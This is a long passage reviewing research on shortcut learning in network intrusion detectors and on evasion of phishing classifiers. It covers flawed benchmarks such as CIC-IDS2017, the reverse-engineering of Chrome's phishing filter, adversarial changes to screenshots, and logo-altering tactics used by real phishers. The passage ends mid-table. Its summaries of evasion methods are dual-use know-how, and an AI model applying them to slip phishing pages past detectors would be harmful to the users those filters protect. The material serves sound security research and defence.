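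4. After 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity, which is the F1 score of the tree's labels measured against the model's.
5. It cuts this tree down to the few branches that handle the most inputs.
6. It repeats the whole process ten times and returns the tree that agrees best with the other nine, which reduces the risk of a misleading result.

An expert then reads the tree. If two or three features are enough to reproduce nearly all the model's decisions, the model may have found a shortcut, or the task may be easy. The expert can also remove the most important features and retrain the model. If accuracy barely falls, the data probably contain further spurious correlations. Trustee does not automate these judgements, and finding no shortcut doesn't show that a model is sound.

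### A classifier that read misaligned headers

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models whose code and data were available. One was a neural network that distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a connection, from other traffic. Researchers build attack detectors in the same way, although this network is not one. Its features were the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%.

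Trustee produced a tree with only three comparisons that matched every decision the network made on the test data. All three used bytes near the beginning of the file that hold no information about whether the traffic used a VPN. They worked because the recordings differed in file format. Every non-VPN recording included an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of network cards, while about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one. From byte 40 onwards, the same position therefore held different information in the two groups. In most VPN samples, byte 49 was a protocol number, either 6 or 17, but in the other samples it was part of a hardware address and nearly always larger than 17. Checking whether byte 49 was at most 17 therefore separated almost all the data.

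To test this explanation, the researchers changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. If the network followed the same rules as the tree, it should have mislabelled all of them, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. Only larger changes lowered the score. It fell to 0.856 when they altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.398, about the level of random guessing, when they altered the first 128 bytes.

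The network had evidently learned several overlapping shortcuts and did not need any single one of them. The tree had reproduced the network's answers perfectly without showing everything they depended on. A tree from Trustee is thus good evidence that a shortcut exists in the data, but finding out how far the model relies on it requires a further experiment.

### Heartbleed after one change

Two other cases used CIC-IDS2017, a benchmark from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Its creators recorded five days of traffic on a test network and summarised it as about 2.8 million flows. A flow is a record of one exchange between two machines, described here by 78 features such as its duration and packet sizes. Many detectors had scored above 99% on this data.

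Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the 13 types of attack in the benchmark. They then examined how it detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a vulnerable server into sending back private data from its memory. The full decision tree that Trustee extracted from the forest had 899 nodes, too many to read, but a version pruned to three branches identified every Heartbleed flow by the size of the largest packet the server returned.

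That rule has some basis, since the attack obtains data through an oversized reply. But when the researchers removed this feature, they found that the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well. This total was high because the benchmark's creators had kept the same connection open from one attack message to the next. The researchers then made 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool and packet sizes, but closed the connection after the server had leaked its data, and the forest detected none of them.

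This failure reflects the data more than the algorithm. A random split had left only three Heartbleed examples for testing. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version of the benchmark, in which only 11 Heartbleed flows remained after cleaning, and excludes them from its experiments. No algorithm can determine from a handful of nearly identical examples which of their common properties are essential to the attack.

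### TTL again

The other CIC-IDS2017 case was nPrintML, a system that uses each header bit of a flow's first five packets as a feature, instead of hand-picked features. This gives it 4,480 features, and it then searches automatically for a good model. Its F1 score on the benchmark was 0.999.

The most important comparisons in Trustee's tree used bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field. The benchmark's creators launched the attacks from outside the test network and recorded harmless traffic from machines inside it. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, which starts the TTL at 64. One large group came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128. Two bits of the TTL were enough to separate that group from everything else.

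Removing the TTL did not solve the problem. The researchers deleted it and other prominent features step by step, retraining the model each time, until only the bits of a single optional header field remained, and the F1 score was still 0.990. With thousands of features and little variety in the traffic, another bit always happened to separate the classes.

The researchers then tested the original model on about 12 hours of traffic from their own campus. They labelled the traffic with Suricata, an intrusion detection system that uses rules for known attacks.

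| Class | Flows | F1 score of nPrintML |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1,337 | 0.722 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.130 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 |
| Average | | 0.282 |

In a port scan, an attacker tries many services on a machine to see which ones respond. Most scans in nPrintML's training data consisted of one packet, so the model had learned to treat a missing second packet as the sign of a scan, but most scans on the campus had a second packet. The test was hard because the campus attacks may have differed from those in the benchmark in important ways, and a flow without a Suricata alert may still be harmful. But an operator who installed the model would have faced the same conditions.

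In January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues, nearly all of whom had also worked on Trustee, reported in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* on nine models they could reproduce from eight papers. Each model had an F1 score close to 1, but they judged that none could be trusted outside the setting in which it was trained. In every case they traced the problem to the training data. The result shows that a near-perfect score is weak evidence in this field, but not how common the problem is, because they found the papers through an informal search and some of the models had nothing to do with attacks.

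### The destination port

Researchers usually delete IP addresses before training because the attackers' addresses give away the label. Many keep the destination port, a number that indicates which service a connection is for, such as 443 for encrypted web pages. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, tested how well the port alone predicts the label by training small random forests on just the port or an equivalent service label. Their data contained equal numbers of harmless and malicious flows, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

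| Dataset | Accuracy from the port or service alone |
|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% |
| UNSW-NB15, full version | 75.7% |
| NSL-KDD, official split | 75.4% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% |

D'hooge and colleagues summarise their accuracy results as 70% to 100%, though a few were lower, including 55.2% on one set of infiltration attacks. The port is most useful for identifying attacks when simulated users visit a handful of services and the attacks are spread over many ports, as in a port scan. It is much less useful when the attacks target ordinary web servers, because the simulated users browse the web too.

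D'hooge and colleagues list 29 published papers, some of them widely cited, that kept the port or similar identifying information. Those who keep the port usually argue that it helps to identify attacks on particular services. D'hooge and colleagues see some merit in this but recommend removing the port from every dataset. The port is a shortcut unless a dataset's creators balance harmless and malicious traffic on each port, which would make the feature useless.

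Mahoney and Chan, by contrast, had accepted the destination port as sound evidence of probes to unused ports. The two positions are compatible. An operator knows which services a real network offers, so a connection to an unused port is a reasonable warning, but in a benchmark the port mostly reflects which services the creators chose to simulate.

Addresses can have a similar effect when models classify encrypted traffic. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) varied how many senders' addresses appeared in both the training and the test data. Accuracy was 32 to 33 percentage points higher when all of the addresses appeared in both than when none did. With addresses and other identifiers masked, the gain was only about 8 points.

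### Attacks made to resemble normal traffic

An intruder who knows what a detector treats as normal can try to make an attack resemble it, which security researchers call mimicry. The idea was familiar by 1999, when MIT Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation included attacks that the organisers had designed to be hard for network monitoring systems to detect.

Mahoney and Chan pointed out that attackers could easily disguise some attacks as normal traffic. In the DARPA data, the only mail connections that skipped the usual opening greeting belonged to two attacks on mail servers. The greeting had nothing to do with the attack, so an attacker could add it. Mahoney and Chan found similar quirks in many other attacks.

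Jacobs and colleagues tested a comparable change on Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from several small neural networks. One of Kitsune's published tests used a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices to attack other machines. Trustee's tree suggested that Kitsune was mainly reacting to the amount of traffic, which was about six times higher during the attack than before it. Arp and colleagues had already found that a simple statistical rule did about as well on this recording. When Jacobs and colleagues edited the recording to spread out the attack's packets, Kitsune's scores for the attack fell into the range of normal traffic.

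Traffic volume is partly a real sign of an attack, because flooding a target requires a lot of traffic. The researchers slowed down a different part of the attack, the infected devices' search for further victims. A real attacker could do the same, but would presumably infect fewer devices per hour. Mimicking normal traffic hampers an attack more when the detector relies on something the attack needs than when it relies on something irrelevant, such as a greeting.

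In all these cases, researchers found the weakness and ran the test themselves. Mahoney and Chan, Jacobs and colleagues, and D'hooge and colleagues do not report any intruder who exploited one of these shortcuts, and there is little public evidence of such intrusions. Spam filter developers, by contrast, could collect thousands of padded messages.

The lack of public cases of intruders exploiting these shortcuts has several possible explanations. Many of the shortcuts belonged to a particular test network, so a detector trained elsewhere would not share them. Jacobs and colleagues also describe network operators as reluctant to install such models, which leaves intruders fewer to attack. Intruders often can't tell whether an attempt raised an alarm, whereas spammers can check whether a test message arrived. A successful evasion may also leave no alarm for anyone to investigate, so the lack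 of public cases doesn't show that none occurred. These detectors also failed on realistic traffic when no one was trying to evade them.

### Whether the benchmarks have been repaired

Researchers have partly repaired some of the best-known benchmarks. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that more than a quarter of the flows in CIC-IDS2017 were meaningless by-products of the software that extracted them. They rebuilt the flows from the raw recording and relabelled them. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) documented further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

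*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) measured the effect of such corrections. A single attack can produce thousands of similar flows, and a random split puts some in the training data and others in the test data. Campos instead held out whole attacks, or whole days where the dataset did not mark individual attacks. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 score for separating attacks from harmless traffic fell from at least 0.997 with random splits to 0.596, and the detector missed more than half of the malicious flows. On the corrected version, the best score was 0.949.

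Correcting the flows and labels therefore made a large difference, though Campos also removed unsuccessful attacks from the corrected data, which may have made the task easier. Relabelling also can't change which machines sent the attacks in the original recording. Good results on one test network don't guarantee good results on another. When Campos trained detectors on the original CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the best F1 score was 0.776. In the opposite direction, it was 0.459.

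Researchers still use the uncorrected data. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls CIC-IDS2017 "a top standard" and describes the version produced with the original extraction software. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) found another shortcut in the benchmark, a conspicuous sequence of three packet lengths in its botnet traffic.

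Some groups have built new datasets. *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025) presents results on one of them, GeNIS, and describes HERA, a tool built in response to errors in the older extraction software. But new datasets can have the same flaws as old ones. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a recent benchmark of traffic from internet-connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, 99.5% of the malicious flows came from a single machine. The benchmark's creators had also recorded each type of attack in a separate period.

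Roy and Minu showed that models could exploit the recording times. They kept whole recording sessions out of the training data and trained a model based on decision trees only on features that describe the traffic's behaviour. Its average F1 score over the two classes was 0.926, which rose to 0.993 when they added timestamps. Deleting the machines' addresses from the full set of features made almost no difference, so the usual precaution would not have revealed the problem.

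*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) reports the same TTL artefact in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, a reworked version of the UNSW-NB15 benchmark. Different machines had again produced the harmless and the malicious traffic, so a model could tell the two apart by their TTL values, as PHAD had done with the DARPA data.

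## The phishing filter built into Google Chrome

Google's Chrome browser contains a machine-learned filter against phishing pages, which imitate a bank or another trusted organisation to obtain passwords and other private data. Chrome has billions of users, and phishers can install it too, so they can study the filter more easily than network intruders can study the detectors they have to evade.

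### Why a browser carries its own filter

Chrome first checks each address against a blacklist of known phishing pages, but a blacklist always lags behind new ones. Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif of Google reported in *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (2010) that most phishing pages stay up for less than a day, so a delay of a few hours makes a blacklist much less useful. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh point out in *PhishLang* (2026) that security companies have more addresses than they can check in time. A filter in the browser can judge a new page while it loads. It also receives the same page as the visitor, whereas a phisher may show a harmless page to the programs that fetch pages for Google.

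Running the filter locally also protects privacy, because Google doesn't need to receive the address of every page a person visits. The filter contacts Google's servers for a closer check only when the local score is high.

The disadvantage is that every Chrome user has a copy of the filter. A phisher can take it apart and test any number of pages on it in private, whereas a spammer can only send test messages to Gmail. The filter must also be small and fast enough to run on an ordinary computer, which limits how much evidence it can use.

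### How Google trained its phishing classifier

The 2010 paper describes a larger classifier that ran on Google's servers and maintained the blacklist. It used features of a page's address, hosting and content. Some reflected things that a phishing page can hardly work without, such as a password field, which appeared on 86.9% of phishing pages and 17.5% of other pages. Other features were hard to fake, such as the domain's reputation with Gmail and the page's PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other sites link to it.

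Google retrained this classifier every day on about ten million pages from the previous three months. Most of the pages came from links in spam, and only about 1% were phishing. The training process labelled most pages automatically, as phishing if they were on Google's blacklist and as harmless if they weren't. Because the classifier itself largely maintained that blacklist, staff reviewed users' reports to stop its errors from reinforcing themselves.

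Whittaker and colleagues reported a sampling bias in these data. About 51,000 of the 103,684 phishing pages in one training set came from a single campaign that imitated one bank. Google had capped the number of pages from any one domain, but the campaign used hundreds of domains. As a result, "online banking" was among the most distinctive terms on 55,326 phishing pages and only 587 other pages, which made it a 99% reliable sign of phishing in that collection. Without the campaign, the figure would have been roughly 88%.

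Even that is higher than it would be on the web at large, because Google removed well-known legitimate sites, including Citibank's, before training. Real banks use the phrase too, so it is a shortcut feature. The shortcut probably did little harm on Google's servers, which also skipped those sites when the filter was in use.

The engineers divided the pages into five periods of almost three weeks and tested the classifier on a period left out of training. A random split could have put pages from the same attack in both the training and test data, but most attacks last only a few days, so splitting by date kept this overlap small. On 1.5 million later pages, the classifier caught 91.9% of the phishing pages with a precision of 99%. The true recall was probably lower, since phishing pages that Google never discovered were counted as harmless.

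Whittaker and colleagues expected phishers to attempt evasion but considered the possible attacks "either limited or expensive". A phishing page has to look like someone else's page and ask the visitor to do something, and they thought a classifier could recognise both. Their argument was reasonable for a classifier that ran on Google's servers and also used hosting and reputation data.

### The 2016 study of Chrome's filter

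In *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), Liang, Su and colleagues examined the version of the filter that Google built into Chrome. It used a page's address, structure (such as forms and links) and wording. It did not use hosting, PageRank or Gmail's reputation scores, so it lacked the evidence that phishers control least.

The filter consisted of 2,130 rules, each with a weight. Nearly every rule combined between one and four features, and it counted only if the page had all of them. The filter computed its score as follows:

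x = w₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + … + w₂₁₃₀v₂₁₃₀

score = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, and vᵢ is the product of the values of its features, each between 0 and 1. The second line converts the sum x into a score between 0 and 1. If the score was at least 0.5 (x ≥ 0), Chrome had Google's servers check the address and blocked the page if they confirmed that it was phishing.

Google had stored the features in scrambled form to conceal them. The researchers nevertheless recovered 1,807 of the rules completely, or 84.8%, and parts of another 196. They then took 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public site that collects reports of phishing, and altered them using what they had learned. All 100 got past the filter in the current version of Chrome. It was enough to add features that counted in a page's favour, and these could all be of the same type:

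| Type of feature added | Fewest needed | Most needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Page structure | 1 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Wording | 1 | 17 | 3.7 |

The filter therefore did not rely entirely on any one type of feature. An imitation of Chase Bank's login page originally scored 0.9986. Adding six phrases lowered its score to 0.2784, which means x fell from about 6.6 to −1.0. Removing features that raised a page's score also worked on all 100 pages and took at most five removals per page.

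Every page needed at least one change, so the filter must have flagged all 100 initially. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they obtained a set in which the filter missed no pages, and their result doesn't show how much phishing the filter normally caught.

The additions exploited shortcut features just as good words do in spam, and a phisher can hide the added content from visitors. The removals are a mixed case, because some of the wording on a phishing page is real evidence that helps deceive the visitor. But the filter recognised that wording only in a particular form, so a phisher could change the form and keep the meaning.

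Liang and colleagues report no response from Google. A study published four years later found that a newer version of the browser still had 2,130 rules and the same number of concealed features. Google had apparently kept the design, though it may have updated the weights.

Better concealment would have slowed the analysis but not prevented it, because the filter has to run on a computer that the attacker controls, where the attacker can always observe it. Closed software offers only limited protection for the same reason, as outsiders showed in 2019 by analysing the model in Cylance's antivirus program. Liang and colleagues concluded that protecting a classifier in users' hands was still an open problem.

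### Evasion in under a second

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) first ran 3,000 phishing sites through Chrome's filter, which flagged 305 of them, about 10%. They then wrote a program that automatically altered these 305 sites while preserving their appearance and function. They objected that some of the changes in the 2016 study had visibly spoiled the page.

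The researchers tested the program with three levels of information about the filter. It had the rules and their weights at the first level, only the rules at the second, and neither at the third, where it received only the score after each attempt. It succeeded on all 305 sites at every level, in less than a second per site on average. Seven sites were harder at the third level and needed between 543 and 1,032 added elements each, but that still took a fraction of a second.

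Screenshots taken before and after the changes were identical. Chrome's filter read the page's code, and very different code can produce the same page on the screen. A phishing page could therefore disguise itself from the filter, although Google's engineers had argued that the need to look and work like the original would prevent this.

Even the third level assumes that the attacker can see the exact score. This is realistic for Chrome, because the browser computes the score on the attacker's own machine. It would be less realistic for a classifier on a company's server, which may reveal only whether it blocked a page.

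With full knowledge of the filter, the program had to change an average of only 1.65 features on sites that scored between 0.9 and 1. Many rules shared the same features, so each change affected about six rules at once. A few changes were therefore enough, even though 72% of the rules had weights between -2 and 2 and no single rule dominated.

Lei and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that some of the rules were unnecessary. They identified 73 rules whose features no other rule used, all concerning a page's words or the sites it linked to. Changing only these features got all 305 phishing sites past the filter. Yet when the researchers switched off such rules, the filter's verdict did not change for any of those sites or for any of 15,000 legitimate ones. Removing the rules would presumably have made evasion harder but not impossible, because many other rules would have remained.

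Other features were real signs of phishing that the program could disguise. For example, a page that steals passwords usually needs a field for typing them, but the code can create that field in more than one way. The researchers found that wording was the weakest evidence, because the program could add or remove it freely. The program could also add every structural feature, but it could remove only some of them without spoiling the page. The researchers recommended relying more on features tied to a page's appearance.

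They also tried the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender, whose workings they did not know. It recognised only 32 of the 305 original sites, so the sample is small:

| What the program knew about Chrome's filter | Altered sites that TrafficLight still caught |
|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 32 of 32 |
| Rules only | 16 of 32 |
| Neither | 6 of 32 |

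The more information the program had about Chrome's filter, the less its changes helped against TrafficLight. With full information, it made a few precise changes that affected only Chrome's filter, while without that information it made many broad ones. A phisher who inspects one detector therefore can't count on getting past another, which is a reason to use several different detectors.

Lei and colleagues proposed a defence that compares the structure of each new page with that of recently caught phishing pages. It recognised all 915 altered versions, three for each site. But it works only if a detector has already caught the original, and a phisher can alter a page before anyone sees it.

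### The image classifier

Google later added a check of a page's appearance, which Miao, Feng and colleagues describe in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Chrome takes a screenshot, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it and passes it to a neural network. The network produces one score for harmless pages and 18 for different kinds of phishing. These 18 probably correspond to companies that phishers often imitate, such as Microsoft and Netflix.

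In a version of the 2016 paper on their group's website, Liang and colleagues had recommended a deep neural network, though unlike Chrome's, theirs would have read the page's code. They expected it to be safer than a list of rules because its features would be too entangled for an attacker to exploit, even with a complete copy of the network. The published version omits this proposal, and three of the researchers later helped to show that a neural network could fail too.

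Miao and colleagues collected 135 phishing pages that the image classifier had flagged. They used a copy of the network to calculate small visible changes to each page, and all 135 altered pages got past the classifier. The calculation averaged 10.7 minutes per page on an ordinary processor, far slower than the attack on the older filter, but a phisher has to do it only once for each page. Twenty of the pages also had to get past the older filter, and the 2016 method still worked.

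The researchers tested whether people would notice the changes by showing altered and original pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each. The students correctly identified a change in 34% of the altered pages, but also reported changes in 33% of the originals. They evidently found it hard to tell the two apart, even though they knew some pages had been altered. The study did not test whether people would go on to enter a password.

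These changes are adversarial perturbations calculated for one particular network, and the study identifies no shortcut feature comparable to a word or a link. A close resemblance to a company's login page is evidence of phishing, but it isn't sufficient because the company's own page looks the same. The difference is the address, and a phisher can't normally use the company's own. Miao and colleagues suggest recognising which login page a screenshot resembles and then comparing the addresses. A phisher would find a mismatch between the addresses much harder to remove than a word.

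Two simple defences helped in their tests. After retraining on 50 of the altered pages, the network caught all of the other 85. Smoothing the screenshots to remove small irregularities let the original network catch 92 of the 135. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for either defence and did not calculate new changes to fool the retrained network. Experience with spam filters suggests that retraining would become less effective once attackers changed their method.

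### How much the other layers help

Google can still blacklist a phishing page that gets past the browser's filter, because it also finds such pages through spam sent to Gmail users and through people's reports. Whittaker and colleagues argued that a phisher who fools the classifier can only delay the blacklisting. They cited an outside test in which, two hours into an attack, Google's blacklist contained 97% of the phishing pages examined.

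But a delay helps an attacker whose page will be gone within a day. The layers are also less independent than they seem. In the design that Liang and colleagues analysed, the browser requested the server check only if the local score was high, so a phishing page that scored low locally also avoided the server check.

The loss from evasion also depends on how much the local filter catches, which seems to be little. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh write that Google's in-browser detector catches only 14% of real-world threats. This is the most recently published figure, but they quote it from an earlier study without giving its date or sample, so it may describe an older version of the filter.

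The other studies make a low rate plausible. Lei and colleagues found a rate of about 10% on their 3,000 sites. In the study by Miao and colleagues, only 20 of the 135 pages (15%) had to get past the older filter, though the sample included only pages that the image classifier had caught. The 91.9% recall from 2010 isn't comparable because it was measured for the server classifier, which had more evidence, and the test relied on Google's own labels.

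The filter can still be useful with a low detection rate, since it is meant to catch new pages that the blacklist has missed. It also has to avoid false alarms on an enormous number of legitimate pages. But the low rate means that most phishers may not have needed any of these attacks, and none of the three evasion studies documents a criminal using one.

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh's own browser extension suggests that a detector in the browser could catch much more. It uses a small language model to read a page's code, and in their tests it caught 91% of new phishing pages, more than twice as many as the next-best tool. It withstood most of the 16 kinds of evasion they tried, and they strengthened it against the others. But they have published the extension, so phishers can inspect it and might still find another kind that works.

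## What phishers do in practice to get past classifiers

Researchers found several ways to get phishing pages past Chrome's filter, but none reported a criminal using one. The best evidence about real phishers comes from security companies, which keep records of pages their detectors handled badly. These records suggest that phishers mostly make crude changes, such as blurring a logo, and rarely if ever calculate changes to fool a particular detector.

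### Guessing and calculating

Many published attacks rely on a gradient, which describes how much a detector's score s would change if each input value xᵢ changed slightly:

gradient = (∂s/∂x₁, ∂s/∂x₂, …, ∂s/∂xₙ)

In a detector that adds up weighted features, the derivative of the score with respect to each feature is that feature's weight, so an attacker who knows the weights already has the gradient. In a neural network that classifies screenshots, the gradient differs from page to page, and an attacker needs a copy of the network or of a similar one to compute it. The attacker can use the gradient to find the small pixel changes that would lower the score most.

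In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether criminals do this. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The database includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so these low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare.

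"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% considered only neural networks and 63% used image data, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on systems in real use. The research literature therefore offers little evidence of what criminals do.

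### One hundred pages from a commercial detector

For direct evidence, the researchers examined the logs of an unnamed security company's phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers with separate tasks, such as recognising logos, comparing pages visually and finding forms. It scores each page, blocks or allows the page based on that score, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

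The researchers looked at pages from July 2022 that imitated the 40 websites phishers targeted most. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of these uncertain pages, looking for any that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. They stopped after finding 100, by which point they had reviewed 4,600 screenshots. The other pages had confused the detector because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a company's new logo.

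The two researchers then worked out independently what the phisher had changed on each of the 100 pages, and settled disagreements in discussion. The table groups the eleven tactics they found:

| What the phisher changed | Tactics and number of pages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the logo image | Blurred 23, cropped 20, stretched 11, masked 3 | 57 |
| Style or choice of logo | Company name in another style 25, different logo 12 | 37 |
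| Presence of name or logo | No company name 16, no logo 13 | 29 |
| Rest of the page | Multiple forms or images 10, background pattern 8, disguised login wording 6 | 24 |

The totals add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Six pages, for example, had neither a logo nor a company name.

The most common tactics hinder software that reads text in images, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Few of these tactics exploit a shortcut feature. A company's logo is real evidence that a page imitates the company, and the phishers tried to hide it from classifiers while leaving enough to deceive a person. Wittel and Wu had seen a similar preference among spammers, who disguised bad words more often than they added good ones. Still, a classifier that recognises a logo only in its usual shape and colours will miss altered versions that people recognise, and phishers can exploit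 this weakness as easily as a shortcut.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the tactics required few resources, were effective and were "unlikely to result from gradient computations". They did not claim to be certain, since only the phishers could confirm how they had made the pages. At the end of the paper, they concede that real attackers may compute gradients, though no one can yet prove it.

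Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* announces a 2023 conference talk by Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence and Kevin Roundy of Norton on evasive phishing pages, and mentions eleven tactics. Both speakers co-wrote the 2022 paper, so the talk probably draws on the same pages and shouldn't count as a second study. Both worked for companies that sell security products, but Robust Intelligence sold protection for AI systems, so it had little to gain from a finding that criminals don't bother with sophisticated attacks on those systems.

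### What the sample could not contain

Analysts received only pages with an uncertain score, which limits what the counts can show. If a phisher had calculated a change so well that the detector classified the page as harmless with high confidence, the page would not be in the sample. Pages that the detector flagged with high confidence are missing too. These may include most pages with blurred logos, in which case blurring is a poor tactic even if it is common among the hundred pages sampled.

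The researchers also chose the pages by eye. Calculated changes can be too small to see, so a page altered that way would probably have been among the 4,500 they set aside. The method was therefore much better at finding crude tactics than subtle ones.

Some of the changes may not have been deliberate. A blurred logo may just be a bad copy, and a phisher may carelessly leave out a company's name. Counting the same features in a sample of pages that the detector caught would have helped show which changes get past it, because a tactic that works should be rarer in that sample.

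Calling some of these pages "evasive" also overstates their success, since an uncertain score only brings a page to an analyst's attention. According to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the pages fooled the model that compares pages visually, but other parts of the company's system identified them.

Finally, phishers had no easy way to study this detector. To learn whether it had recognised a page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. They could have computed gradients only for a substitute model of their own. The result is therefore weak evidence of what phishers do with a detector they can reverse-engineer, such as the filter in Chrome.

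### Guessing without feedback

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) measured how much a phisher can achieve by guessing. The study built 18 detectors by combining two collections of web pages, three learning algorithms and three sets of features (from a page's address, its code or both). In the main scenario, the phisher knows some of the features such detectors commonly use, but knows nothing about the model or its training data and never sees its outputs. The phisher can change only the phishing page itself.

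The researchers repeated each test 50 times with different random samples to distinguish real losses from chance. They put the loss from these low-effort attacks at 3% to 10%, but some of their detectors lost far more. On one dataset, a logistic regression model that used both kinds of features went from catching 86% of phishing pages to catching 36%. A random forest and a neural network still caught about 80%, down from nearly 95%.

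The random forest showed no significant loss on the other collection (p = 0.22, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time). The researchers call this detector immune, which is a little strong, because the result doesn't rule out a small loss.

Some of phishers' guesses about how to evade detection made their pages easier to detect. In one collection, a random forest that used only web addresses caught 56% of the original phishing pages, but about 84% after the phisher's changes. Spammers' use of random dictionary words had backfired in the same way.

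Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan also tested attackers who could alter the data inside the detector. These attackers did much more damage, but they would first have to break into the system. The researchers consider the low-effort attacks the greater practical concern, because phishers create thousands of sites every day and can automate such attacks in a few lines of code. At that volume, even a 1% drop in detection lets more pages through.

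### Experts who could see the score

Skilled attackers did far better when they could test their pages in a contest that CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes. The company gave nine entrants ten phishing pages and access to seven models that classified a page by its code. The entrants had to alter each page so that it looked the same in a browser but every model's estimated probability of phishing fell below 0.1. They could make unlimited attempts and saw the exact score each time.

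The first model used its features as they were. Each later model limited the values of more features, so that entrants couldn't win by pushing a single feature to an extreme. Four entrants still got all ten pages past all seven models.

Ties went to the entrant who had sent the models the fewest queries. The four perfect entries used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The last-place entrant used 110,222 but succeeded with only three of the 70 combinations of page and model.

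CUJO AI describes its own solution and those of the first- and third-placed teams. All three disguised the phishing content so that the models couldn't interpret it, and surrounded it with harmless-looking material. Unlike most of the tactics in the July 2022 sample, this approach exploits shortcut features. The added material worked much as good words do in spam.

The contest's rules favoured expertise over calculation, which limits what can be concluded from expertise seeming to win. The winning team said it had considered building a copy of the models, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea because the leader at the time had used so few. Apruzzese and colleagues, who analysed the contest data, point out that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished after 12 days, while the winning pair submitted their solution on day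 42. The fourth-placed team had probably automated its attack and put in little human work. A criminal who can query a detector freely might well prefer to automate too.

Apruzzese and colleagues report a similar result from the contest's 2020 malware track. The best defence stopped 77% of the altered malware that entrants submitted, but the winning attackers used a simple, well-known technique to get all their samples past every detector.

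### Logo detectors on real phishing pages

Crude changes to a logo can get a phishing page past detectors that rely on recognising logos. Such a detector compares any logo on the page with a list of known logos and raises an alarm if the page's address doesn't belong to the company it has recognised. Miao and colleagues had recommended a similar comparison for Chrome. But if the detector fails to recognise the company, it never checks the address.

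In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors that compare logos or whole screenshots. They gave all seven the same information about brands and collected 451,514 real phishing pages dating from July 2021 to July 2023. The detectors performed 20.7% worse than in their original tests on selected data. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of the legitimate ones.

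The researchers examined 6,000 failures and described three ways in which phishers got past the detectors. Some pages interfered with a step the detector needs, for instance by leaving out the login form. Others had a logo or layout that the model represented much like harmless ones. A third group made simple changes, such as removing the logo or altering its colour.

Phishers' tactics caused only part of the drop in performance. Companies also change their logos and page designs, so a fixed list of known logos goes out of date, and the test included brands that the detectors had never learned. But the researchers confirmed the weakness in a separate experiment with logos from 110 popular websites. Both simple visible changes and calculated ones seriously weakened the logo-based detectors, so a phisher would have little reason to use the calculated ones.

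### Whether people notice the changes

A phishing page also has to deceive its visitor, and a change that fools the detector may make the page less convincing. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this on 470 people in the United States. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them legitimate. For half of the participants, the other eight were ordinary phishing pages. The rest saw real evasive pages from the July 2022 sample and pages the researchers had altered to get past their own detector.

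| Phishing pages shown | Share recognised as phishing |
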